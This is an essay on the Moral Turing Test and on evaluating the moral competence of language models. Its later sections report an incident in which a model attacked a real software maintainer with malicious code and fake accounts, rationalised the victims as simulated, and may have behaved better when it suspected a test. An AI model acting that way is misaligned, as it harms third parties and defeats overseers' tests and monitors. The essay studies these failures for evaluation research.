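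Gerdes and Øhrstrøm draw a stronger conclusion. They think any formal system of moral reasoning will eventually produce a result that people are right to reject, so human ethics is, in principle, beyond any system engineers could build. Spooner's case doesn't support this. He isn't obviously right, since doctors with too few beds also have to consider who is likely to survive. And even if the robot's rule is bad, people also follow bad rules and have to revise them, as Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept.

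The result of a comparison also depends on how well the human behaves. If the human clerk had pocketed the £200, a machine that merely ignored the overcharge would be judged more moral. The result depends, too, on how the experimenters combine the judges' verdicts. A machine might do slightly better than a person in 97 cases out of 100 and mistakenly evict a family in each of the other three. It would win on a simple count, even though its mistakes were serious. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm avoid this by looking for the agent that is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations, a standard very few people would meet.

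A more basic difficulty is that the judges compare conduct, and something can do good without being a moral agent. Stahl points out in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) that on a crude utilitarian view even a working water tap would be moral, because it does some good just by functioning. A tap would also compare well with a plumber who cheats his customers. The plumber would lose nearly every comparison with a decent person, but he is still a moral agent, which is why we can blame him. So the comparative version of the test can pass things that aren't moral agents and fail things that are.

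James Moor defended the original Turing test as a source of inductive evidence. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm report that he later distinguished machines that merely affect people for good or ill from *implicit* ethical agents, which designers build to avoid bad outcomes. A cash machine that blocks suspicious purchases is an implicit ethical agent. *Explicit* ethical agents can reason about ethics within some limited area, and *full* ethical agents have consciousness, intentions and free will, as people do. The cash machine could pass a comparative test against a careless bank employee, though nobody thinks that the machine itself acts rightly or wrongly.

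In *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), Colin Allen describes driving from Texas to California and having his credit card refused at a petrol station. A computer had flagged his account because the card was used almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no purchases in between. He phoned the company, and an employee listened to his explanation and removed the flag. Allen, Wallach and Smit ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation in the same way. They set aside whether machines can be genuinely ethical and consider how to make them act *as if* they were moral agents.

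The comparative version suits this practical aim much better. According to the research-summary site CogSci Summaries, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson recommend it for assessing machines such as their own EthEl, which decides when to remind patients to take their medication and when a refusal is serious enough to report. We can find out whether EthEl makes these decisions as well as a nurse would, even if we don't know whether it is a moral agent. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also describe the comparative version as a tool for assessing risk. They want robots to do better than human beings because a robot only as reliable as we are would not be reliable enough.

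### Knowing which facts matter

Stahl doubted that computers would get far enough for any of this to matter. He gave them favourable conditions, assuming that moral statements can be true or false and that judges wouldn't expect appeals to emotion or intuition. A computer then seems to have some advantages. A utilitarian has to add up the benefits and harms of each option, and computers are good at addition. Kant's ethics requires us to check whether everyone could follow the principle we are acting on, which is partly a matter of logic. A machine without emotions might also be more impartial.

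Stahl then imagines pushing an old lady off the pavement into the street. Whether this was wrong depends on facts that the description leaves out. Perhaps a reckless skater was about to hit her, or she had asked for a push, or a lorry was coming and the pusher wanted her dead. A bird might have startled the pusher, or drugs might have affected his judgement. There is no end to the facts about the situation, and most of them, such as the colour of her coat, don't matter. No rule specifies in advance which ones do. Stahl thinks people can tell because they understand the situation, whereas a computer processes data without knowing what it means. His argument runs as follows:

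1. To pass the Moral Turing Test, a machine has to pick out the morally relevant facts.
2. To pick them out, it has to grasp what the situation means.
3. Computers don't grasp what anything means.
4. So computers will fail the test.

Stahl supports the third step with Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use in the language. To learn what moral words mean, a computer would have to take part in that use, particularly in moral discussion, but it would already need to know what the words mean to take part. Children get out of this circle by growing up among people who talk to them. Stahl thought a machine might need to do something similar, and would probably need a body, emotions and an ability to learn.

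Stahl was writing about the computers of 2004, and he said it would be difficult to show that computers could *never* understand meaning. Language models have since learned how people use words from enormous numbers of examples, instead of following rules that programmers wrote for each case. They therefore have at least one thing Stahl asked for, the ability to learn, although they have had no childhood and most have no body. If one of them reliably passes the test, at least one of his first three steps must be wrong. Someone who still believes that computers grasp nothing would have to accept that a machine can find the relevant facts without grasping the situation, which removes Stahl's reason for expecting it to fail. They could still raise an objection like Searle's, which doesn't depend on how the machine performs.

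Stahl also concedes that there is no good reason to think a machine that passed the ordinary Turing test couldn't pass the moral one. This seems right, since an interrogator in the ordinary test can already ask about overcharged tenants. The conversation version of the moral test therefore narrows the choice of subjects without giving the interrogator any new way to catch the machine out. But Stahl says it would take another debate to decide what a pass meant for the machine's status.

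Gerdes and Øhrstrøm face the same problem about relevant facts but are more hopeful. They start from the logician Arthur Prior's 1949 claim that we could infer our true obligations automatically if we knew everything about the situation and the relevant moral rules. Only a god could know all that, but an engineer can describe a limited situation, such as a hospital ward during one shift, and program a machine to reason about it.

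Part of their proposal is a logic for choices about the future. They write F(1)*p* for "*p* will be true tomorrow", M for "it is possible that" and O for "it is obligatory that". Let *p* be "the tenant has the £200". When the clerk is deciding what to do, MF(1)*p* and MF(1)¬*p* are both true: the tenant may have the money tomorrow, or may not. A machine that reasons about obligations needs principles connecting O with M, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm consider two, in which *x* is the number of days from now:

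OF(*x*)*p* → MF(*x*)*p*

¬MF(*x*)*p* → O¬F(*x*)*p*

The first formula is the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can". If the tenant ought to have the money tomorrow, then it must be possible for the tenant to have it by then. The second is the stranger principle that whatever is impossible is forbidden. By this principle, if the money can't arrive tomorrow because the banks are closed, then it ought not to arrive, although nobody could break this rule. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm don't decide which principles of this kind a machine should use.

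Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also don't think that a machine that reasoned in this way would be a moral agent like us. Following the computer scientist Drew McDermott, they distinguish ethical *reasoning* from ethical *decision-making*. A real decision-maker can feel a conflict between what is right and what is in its own interest, and can choose its own interest. The human clerk, for example, may want to go home at five o'clock. A machine can pass the test without being tempted, as long as it can represent what it is for someone to choose freely. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm therefore call passing "only one early step" towards building an artificial moral agent. They defend the test because performance is all that we can observe in anyone, human or robot. But the test is of moral reasoning, and their own distinction implies that a machine could pass it without ever making a moral decision.

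### Words, deeds and designs

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, also think the test examines the wrong ability. They distinguish making a moral judgement about an action from performing a morally significant action. A person can correctly say that it is good to help people in need without ever helping anyone. When an interrogator tells a machine that Mr X lied and asks whether this was wrong, a sensible answer shows only that the machine can make moral judgements.

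This is a good objection to the conversation version, and it is why Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed other versions. Thomas and Hussain argue that it also applies to the action version, because that version uses descriptions of actions rather than the actions themselves. But there the interrogator reads the descriptions and makes the judgement, after the machine has already acted. Courts also rely on descriptions of what people did, and that doesn't make a trial a test of the defendant's ability to describe things. False descriptions would be a problem, but the remedy would be better witnesses. Thomas and Hussain don't discuss the comparative version, but the same reply would apply to it because it also uses descriptions of real conduct.

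Another weakness of the descriptions is that the experimenter may have to remove morally important details to hide which agent is the machine. Suppose the human clerk had stayed at work until nine on Friday to repay the tenant, and missed a daughter's birthday dinner. Many people would admire the clerk more for this, but mentioning the dinner would reveal which agent is human. If the experimenter leaves it out, the judges will compare what the two agents did without knowing what either gave up to do it.

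Words are also harder to separate from deeds than Thomas and Hussain suggest. When a chatbot lies to a customer or gives someone dangerous advice, it is acting by talking. An interrogator in the conversation version could therefore examine some of the machine's conduct directly, such as whether it tells the truth when a lie would be convenient. But if the interrogator asks "Are you a machine?", an honest machine will say yes and lose. We could treat a false answer as part of a game that everyone has agreed to play, as we do when an actor claims to be the Prince of Denmark, but then the machine's honesty during the game would be weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere.

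Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that imitation is the wrong basis for assessing machines, even when the judges look at actions for which somebody could be held to account. They thought a machine could pass by deceiving the judges, despite reasoning badly, or while behaving worse than it could. The letting agency could face all of these problems. Its machine might repay tenants only when it detected that somebody was checking. Or it might be able to examine every account in the building, but stop after one because a human clerk would have stopped there.

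Bad reasoning is perhaps the best example. Suppose the machine repaid the tenant because a rule in its program tells it to clear any old balance that ends in two zeros. The judges will see only a prompt refund. The next tenant, whom the agency overcharged by £187, will get nothing. A judge who could set new problems might discover this by varying the amount, if they thought to do so, but a programmer who read the rule would notice the problem at once. *The Moral Turing Test within the Frame* (Antipov, 2025) also lists the risk of programming errors among the test's limitations, along with imitation and the machine's lack of understanding.

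Arnold and Scheutz instead propose *verification*, in which designers give a machine a reasoning process that people can inspect and hold to account, and check that this process reliably determines how the machine will behave. That would be a better way to find the rule about zeros. It works less well for a language model, which has no list of rules to read. Researchers can learn something about how such a model reaches its answers, but they can't look up its reason for refunding a tenant, so in practice they still rely heavily on observing its behaviour. Verification doesn't avoid moral disagreement either, because somebody has to decide which reasoning to approve, and Spooner would object to the robot in the river even if its design were fully transparent.

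Verification doesn't show that something is a moral agent either. Suppose the agency replaces the faulty rule with a short program that finds every overcharge and repays it. An expert could verify the whole program in an afternoon, and it would probably treat tenants better than most clerks do, but the program itself wouldn't be acting rightly or wrongly. Arnold and Scheutz proposed verification as a way to evaluate the moral performance of autonomous systems, and it is sensible for that purpose. Inspecting a system's design may also help us rule out some candidates for moral agency, such as the short program, but we would still need a theory of what to look for in the others.

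Parthemore and Whitby, in *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking “natural” ethics*, offer part of such a theory. They define a moral agent as something that can take responsibility for what it does and that others can hold responsible. In their description of the Moral Turing Test, something counts as a moral agent if it makes the right decision often enough. This is a natural simplification of what Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed, though judges in their versions never mark decisions against a list of correct answers. Parthemore and Whitby doubt that any existing machine could meet even that standard. But their main objection to calling these machines moral agents is that the machines can't really make decisions or take responsibility for them, and better rules wouldn't change that.

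Instead of using a single score, they hold that a morally right action must combine the right motives, means and consequences. Repaying the tenant has good consequences, but the means were wrong if the clerk took the £200 from another tenant's deposit, and the motive was wrong if the clerk did it only to get a colleague into trouble. Judges in the action and comparative versions could discover the wrong means from a sufficiently detailed description, but would find it much harder to discover the wrong motive.

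This is a demanding standard, and Parthemore and Whitby expect people to fall short of it often. They say machines shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than humans can achieve, but also that we should be much less ready to excuse ourselves. It isn't a replacement test for moral agency, because a clerk who repays the money out of spite fails this standard but is still a moral agent and open to criticism. To find out whether the clerk is an agent, on their definition, we would have to look at the clerk's capacity to take responsibility. Conduct gives some evidence of that capacity, especially in whether someone who makes a mistake admits and corrects it or blames the computer.

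### Is passing enough?

*The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn 2024), published in *Philosophy and Technology*, is the most direct recent defence of the test. Bohn asks whether an artificial intelligence can act morally, and defends the test as "a good sufficiency test" of whether it does. If passing is sufficient, a machine that passes acts morally, but failing does not show that a machine doesn't.

This makes the test easier to defend in one respect. A sufficiency test can miss some machines that act morally, just as a very strict driving test can fail many good drivers. The conscientious machine that gave itself away on Friday afternoon is therefore no longer a counterexample. Only a case in which something passes without acting morally would count against Bohn's claim.

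Whether there are such cases depends on what "acting morally" means. If it means doing what morality requires, for whatever reason, a long record of good conduct shows almost by definition that the machine has acted morally. But the short program that repays every overcharge also acts morally in this sense. If it means acting for moral reasons, a machine that behaved well only to win approval would be a counterexample, at least if it wanted approval so consistently that no judge could detect the motive. Anyone who thinks passing is sufficient in this second sense has to defend two claims. The first is that the judges have seen enough of the machine's behaviour to know how it would behave in other situations. The second is that anything that behaves so well in all those situations always, or almost always, does so for moral reasons.

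More testing can support the first claim. Bohn's abstract describes a single behavioural test and doesn't mention building up a case from repeated passes, but even a single verdict takes many rounds. Under Allen, Varner and Zinser's original criterion, a machine passes if interrogators can't identify it more often than they would by guessing, and one game can't show that. Suppose the interrogators are right in 14 games out of 20. People tossing coins would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time. Scientists usually want this figure below 5 per cent before they rule out luck, so the machine would pass. If the interrogators were equally accurate over 200 games, getting 140 right, the probability of doing so well by luck would be less than one in ten million, and the machine would fail. A small experiment therefore makes the test easier to pass, but a sufficiency test should be hard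 to pass.

These rounds make the verdict more reliable, but they don't support the second claim, that the machine acts for moral reasons. To support that claim, judges would need varied cases in which a machine with another motive, or none, would probably behave differently, such as a refund that nobody would ever hear about. A test with enough of these cases could lend some support to Bohn's claim if it means that passing makes it very likely that a machine acts morally. But if it means that passing guarantees this, one possible exception would refute it, just as Block's look-up machine refutes the claim that passing the ordinary test guarantees intelligence.

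Diane Proudfoot replied in the same journal later in 2024 with *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn (2025) answered in the three-page *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*. The contrast in Proudfoot's title matters because the moral test gets much of its appeal from Turing's, and a good argument for one may not support the other. Proudfoot's general view of Turing suggests one way the two tests could differ. As Wheeler (2020) explains in *Deceptive Appearances*, Proudfoot argued in 2013 that Turing thought of intelligence as *response-dependent*, meaning that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how suitable observers would respond to it. On that reading, when an interrogator takes the machine for a thinker, that response can be part of what makes the machine intelligent, as well as evidence that it is.

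A defender of the Moral Turing Test can't simply assume that the same is true of acting morally. When the letting agency's machine repaid the tenant, it either had a moral reason or it didn't. The interrogator read about the refund only afterwards, so it is hard to see how the interrogator's response could change why the machine made it.

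## How have language models done on moral tests, in words and in conduct?

Aharoni and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Moral Turing Test, which, as far as they knew, nobody had systematically tried on a machine before. They used simplified forms of the original version, in which people try to identify the machine, and the comparative version, in which people judge which agent is more moral. GPT-4 passed the comparative version but failed the original.

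### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

The experiment used ten short descriptions of people doing something wrong or improper. In one, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. In another, somebody wears a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the experimenters kept the best answer for each. GPT-4 answered once for each description, within a limit of 600 characters because its initial answers had been much longer.

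Of the 299 American adults who completed the survey, 286 passed attention checks and were included in the analysis. They read each student's answer beside GPT-4's without knowing that a computer had written either. For each of ten qualities, they chose one answer or said they had no preference. They rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the students, and as the better person, and they agreed with it more often. There was no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Only seven people guessed that a machine had written some of the answers.

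But the margins were modest. On intelligence, the average participant favoured GPT-4 on about three more of the ten pairs than they favoured the student. On virtue, the difference was about one pair.

The experimenters then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants chose correctly about 71 per cent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 58 per cent for a case of arson to 82 per cent for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. Four out of five participants were right more than half the time.

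When participants explained how they could tell which answers were GPT-4's, the clues they chose most often were word choice and length, each selected by 70 per cent. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. GPT-4's answers were also judged better than the students', which may have helped participants identify them. Nobody had asked GPT-4 to write like a student, and such instructions made a great difference in Jones and Bergen's experiments. So we can learn little about GPT-4's grasp of morality from its failure to pass as human.

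The model's success in the comparison doesn't tell us much more. Participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, and they were mostly comparing two explanations of something they already believed, such as that armed robbery is wrong. The human explanations were also just a few sentences written by undergraduates. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that Dillion and colleagues used a stronger human comparison in 2025 and found that people credited a language model with about as much moral expertise as an expert ethicist. That makes it hard to explain the earlier result by weak human answers alone, but it is still a finding about how the advice seemed to its readers.

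### What the tests leave out

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is built around the distinction between moral performance and moral competence. A model shows moral *performance* if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral *competence* if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that had memorised the right answers to a hundred dilemmas would perform perfectly on those, but nobody could rely on it for a new one. An article from UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of deciding who should receive an organ transplant.

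The road map recommends combining adversarial evaluations, which are designed to make a model's apparent competence break down, with confirmatory ones, which look for positive evidence of competence. It also warns that testers can't simply mark answers right or wrong, because moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and people across the world who use the same model disagree about what is right.

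*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. Researchers looked at the model's verdicts in all but one of the papers, but asked it to justify them in only 33. In 52 papers, they compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid volunteers or experts. Only 28 papers checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and only ten assessed whether its verdict was one that a reasonable person could hold.

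The survey's main criticism is of what it calls "moral packaging", which means that a typical test question has already picked out the facts that matter. Suppose we tell a model that a letting agency overcharged a former tenant by £200 and ask what the clerk should do. We have already pointed to the moral problem, whereas a clerk in the office would have to notice the overcharge among thousands of ordinary entries and realise that it was more than a bookkeeping matter. By the survey's count, only one of the 69 papers had models find the moral problems in a raw stream of information.

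Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. This gap matters if Stahl was right that we can't judge someone for pushing an old lady off the pavement until we know why they did it. A model that asked whether the push was meant to save her from an oncoming skater would show better judgement than one that condemned it at once, even if the condemnation matched the majority verdict.

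Nearly all the papers, 66 of them, used a fixed set of cases. This makes it easy to compare models, but it rules out adaptive testing. Newer models may also have trained on the published questions, so they could pass repeatedly by remembering the answers. To address this, some researchers have started to write new cases for each test or change them as the test goes on.

### Marking the philosophers' marking schemes

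Some researchers have tried to assess the reasoning instead of the verdict. MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a rubric written by a professional philosopher. Each rubric lists 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis, such as considering a particular person's interests. A separate language model judges whether each answer meets each criterion. Even leading models met only around 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria, weighted by importance.

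Zhu and Lazar argue that this result underestimates the models because the philosophers listed everything that might matter, while the models wrote essays, and a good essay leaves some things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked seven models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, then checked how many of the philosophers' points those rubrics included.

| Model | Philosophers' points in its rubric | Philosophers' points in its essay |
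|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Models also raised points that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics by eleven models with the philosophers' on another set of 100 dilemmas. They counted 5,748 instances of a point that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 of one that appeared only in the philosopher's. The comparison favoured the humans, because Zhu and Lazar had chosen dilemmas that seemed especially rich in points only the philosophers had made. They also found that 44 per cent of what the philosophers had written didn't meet MoReBench's own requirement of generality. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote it, the models' essay scores rose by an average of 18.4 percentage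 points.

This is good evidence against the claim that models overlook what matters in a dilemma, at least when someone has already set out the dilemma for them. It is weaker evidence about how well they reason. Four small models did nearly as well as the three leading ones at writing rubrics, and Mistral 7B did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge, which may be true. But a long list of standard considerations, such as consent, fairness and who might get hurt, would probably cover most of a philosopher's points in almost any dilemma. Such different models may have scored alike because the test measures how thorough their lists are.

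Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is different from organising them into a sound argument. A model could write a rubric that lists everything relevant and still let something irrelevant decide its judgement, and the rubric wouldn't reveal this weakness. They cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in scenarios that weren't very ambiguous.

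### The whistleblower's motives

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found another way in which good verdicts can mislead. They used an existing psychological study in which people read about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and, depending on the version, keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People had rated the physician's moral character and four possible motives, including a sense of duty, a wish to help others and a wish to harm a colleague. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models and asked each to answer as 200 different people for every version of the story.

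The models mostly agreed with people that speaking up showed better character than silence. In the main comparison, with 125 people, each model's average character ratings correlated with the human averages at between 0.90 and 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. The models and people agreed much less about why the physician had spoken up. The table shows how much the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

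| Who gave the ratings | Moral character | Wish to help others | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People thought the whistleblower had a better character than the silent physician, but was no keener to help others and somewhat more hostile. Every model rated the whistleblower as much keener to help, and most rated the whistleblower as no more hostile or only slightly more so. People who saw the physician as hostile also tended to think worse of the physician's character. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

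A model's ratings of character can correlate highly with people's and still disagree with them, because the correlation is calculated from only four averages. Llama's correlation with the human ratings was 0.92, yet it rated the silent physician (4.09) and the one who went to the newspaper (4.08) almost the same.

The study doesn't show that the models judged badly. People may be too suspicious of whistleblowers, and the models' more charitable view could be right. The models were also playing the parts of other people, so the results may show how well they imitate survey respondents rather than how they would judge the physician themselves. Wu and Dreher don't claim to know what caused the difference. Their study does show that a judge who asked only for verdicts would have found close agreement and missed the disagreement about why the physician acted. An adaptive judge who asked "Why do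 you think she did it?" might have found it.

### Moral concepts inside the model

Besides looking at a model's verdicts, researchers can examine what happens inside it as it reads. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 models to find out whether the models have organised moral concepts or just reproduce the patterns of moral language. The study used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

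To find a model's representation of care, for example, the researchers recorded its internal activity as it read short scenarios about care, and averaged it. They did the same with scenarios about other things, then subtracted the second average from the first to get the pattern of activity that distinguished care. They gave the model Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral concern, without showing it the labels, and measured how strongly each post produced each pattern. The patterns separated the posts in much the same way as the human labels did. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern, the model's moral answers shifted in the expected direction.

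This last step shows that the patterns help to produce the answers, which is evidence that the model does more than match strings of words. But a confidence trickster also needs a well-organised concept of fairness to sound fair, so we can't tell from a model's moral concepts whether it will act on them.

Snoswell and colleagues think that current models understand morality far better than they act on it. They describe this gap as an opportunity, since developers could use the understanding to train better behaviour. The gap also means that tests of moral conversation may overstate how well models behave.

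### What Claude Mythos 5 did

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to compare models' words with their conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which a model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had attempted the exercise 43 times (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

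In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards, and it acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

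Mythos 5 may have thought that the people it was targeting were not real. In the reasoning it wrote out before acting, it described them as simulated "personas" who were part of the exercise. An honest mistake would make its conduct much less troubling, since attacking an imaginary person harms nobody. In a study for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access.

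During long tasks, the software that runs a model periodically summarises the model's earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then either let Mythos 5 continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

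When the investigators asked Mythos 5, the additions made a large difference to its answers. With about four of them, it said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When they let it carry on, the additions did not change how often it attacked, and it continued in every run they observed, even with all 16. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

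Information that the victim was real did nothing to stop Mythos 5's attacks, but adding an outright prohibition stopped most of them. In this task, at least, the model seems to have responded much more to being forbidden to attack than to the fact that made attacking wrong.

When asked about the maintainer, Mythos 5 gave the answer a decent person would give, but with the same information it went on with the attack. A judge who only talked to the model would have had no reason to suspect this. Cases of this kind led Allen, Varner and Zinser to propose judging actions.

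### Bad reasons and no reasons

It is less clear why the answers and the conduct differed. Harm may not have come up in Mythos 5's reasoning while it was working, just as people absorbed in a job may not ask whether they should be doing it. Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for this when they gave the replay to other models. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

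Alternatively, the model may have considered the question and found a way to dismiss it. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the software project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI. This doesn't follow, because many human programmers use such assistants. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

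Random mistakes would probably have gone both ways. A lack of ability doesn't explain Mythos 5's mistakes either, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that it was engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that would let it finish its task influenced how it weighed the evidence. They add that they had little information about its training, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

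Mythos 5 was the worst case, but in the same replay six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would cause harm. But when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and conduct in just three models. They also tested eight models in 100 new simulated exercises, each with a chance to attack somebody who wasn't part of the exercise.

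| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
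| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both got perfect scores, but they mostly gave different kinds of reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 usually wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 usually wrote that it wouldn't work. If those are the real reasons, making an attack easier would make GPT-5.5 more likely to attack but not Opus 5.5, so a change of circumstances would show the difference between them, as it might with Ruth and Daniel.

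### When the model suspects a test

In the same table, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, hardly ever attacked anyone. But in its written reasoning, Mythos 5 suspected a test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say that such suspicions generally led models not to attack, so they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

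Tests could greatly understate how often a model does something harmful if it can usually tell them from real jobs. Suppose a model does something harmful in 20 per cent of the jobs it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests, and that it classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will then do something harmful in 1 per cent of tests (20 per cent of the 5 per cent it misclassifies) and in 19 per cent of real jobs (20 per cent of the 95 per cent it classifies correctly).

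More tests of the same kind won't reveal whether a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere. A thousand more would make researchers very sure of the 1 per cent figure, which is correct for tests but badly wrong elsewhere. An improved model that misbehaved 1 per cent of the time everywhere would produce the same test results, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is one. Shieber's argument doesn't help, because it requires a random sample, and if a model can recognise tests, researchers are sampling only situations that look like tests.

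Regulators faced the same problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced the exhaust fumes only during them. A language model could come to behave similarly without anyone intending it, for instance if its training rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that resembled tests.

Researchers could look only at runs in which the model never mentions a test. This helps with Mythos 5, which hardly ever said it suspected a test, so those stated suspicions can't explain much of its high rate of attack. But silence is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was a test of its behaviour 45 per cent of the time, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2 per cent of runs. The question may have given it the idea, or it may have had the information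 all along and not written it down.

Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks its victims are fictional has less reason to hold back, and might do things to them that it would not do to a real person. The same simulated exercise can also lead a model to think somebody is grading its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well. The exercise can therefore hide bad dispositions in one model and exaggerate them in another.

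Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 said so about people who were real. In some separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had accidentally connected it to the open internet. In such a case, a model that behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real could do serious harm because of the testers' mistake.

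An alternative is to watch what models do in ordinary use, where there is no test to detect, but then a person or program has to recognise misconduct when it happens. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Simulations already reveal little about some models, because their outputs so often question whether what they are shown is real. In 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs in the new exercises, its output described the results it was getting as fabricated. The investigators left it out of their analysis of the replay because they couldn't be confident in the results.

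## Does the cumulative argument carry over from thought to moral agency?

Mythos 5 gave decent answers when asked and did the opposite at work, so nobody has to decide what its good answers prove. A later machine might do better. Suppose it answers hundreds of varied moral questions sensibly, including the follow-up questions, and behaves well in every situation its judges can arrange. Someone who accepts the cumulative argument about thought could then reason as follows:

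1. If a machine passes enough varied tests of thinking, we are justified in saying that it thinks.
2. Moral competence shows in behaviour just as thinking does.
3. So if a machine passes enough varied moral tests, we are justified in saying that it is morally competent.
4. Whatever is morally competent is a moral agent.
5. So if a machine passes enough varied moral tests, we are justified in saying that it is a moral agent.

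The "enough varied tests" in the opening premise must include some that an unthinking mimic would probably fail. Searle would still reject the premise, but most other people could accept it. The moral tests must likewise include questions that a moral mimic would probably fail, and it is much less clear that anyone can write such questions.

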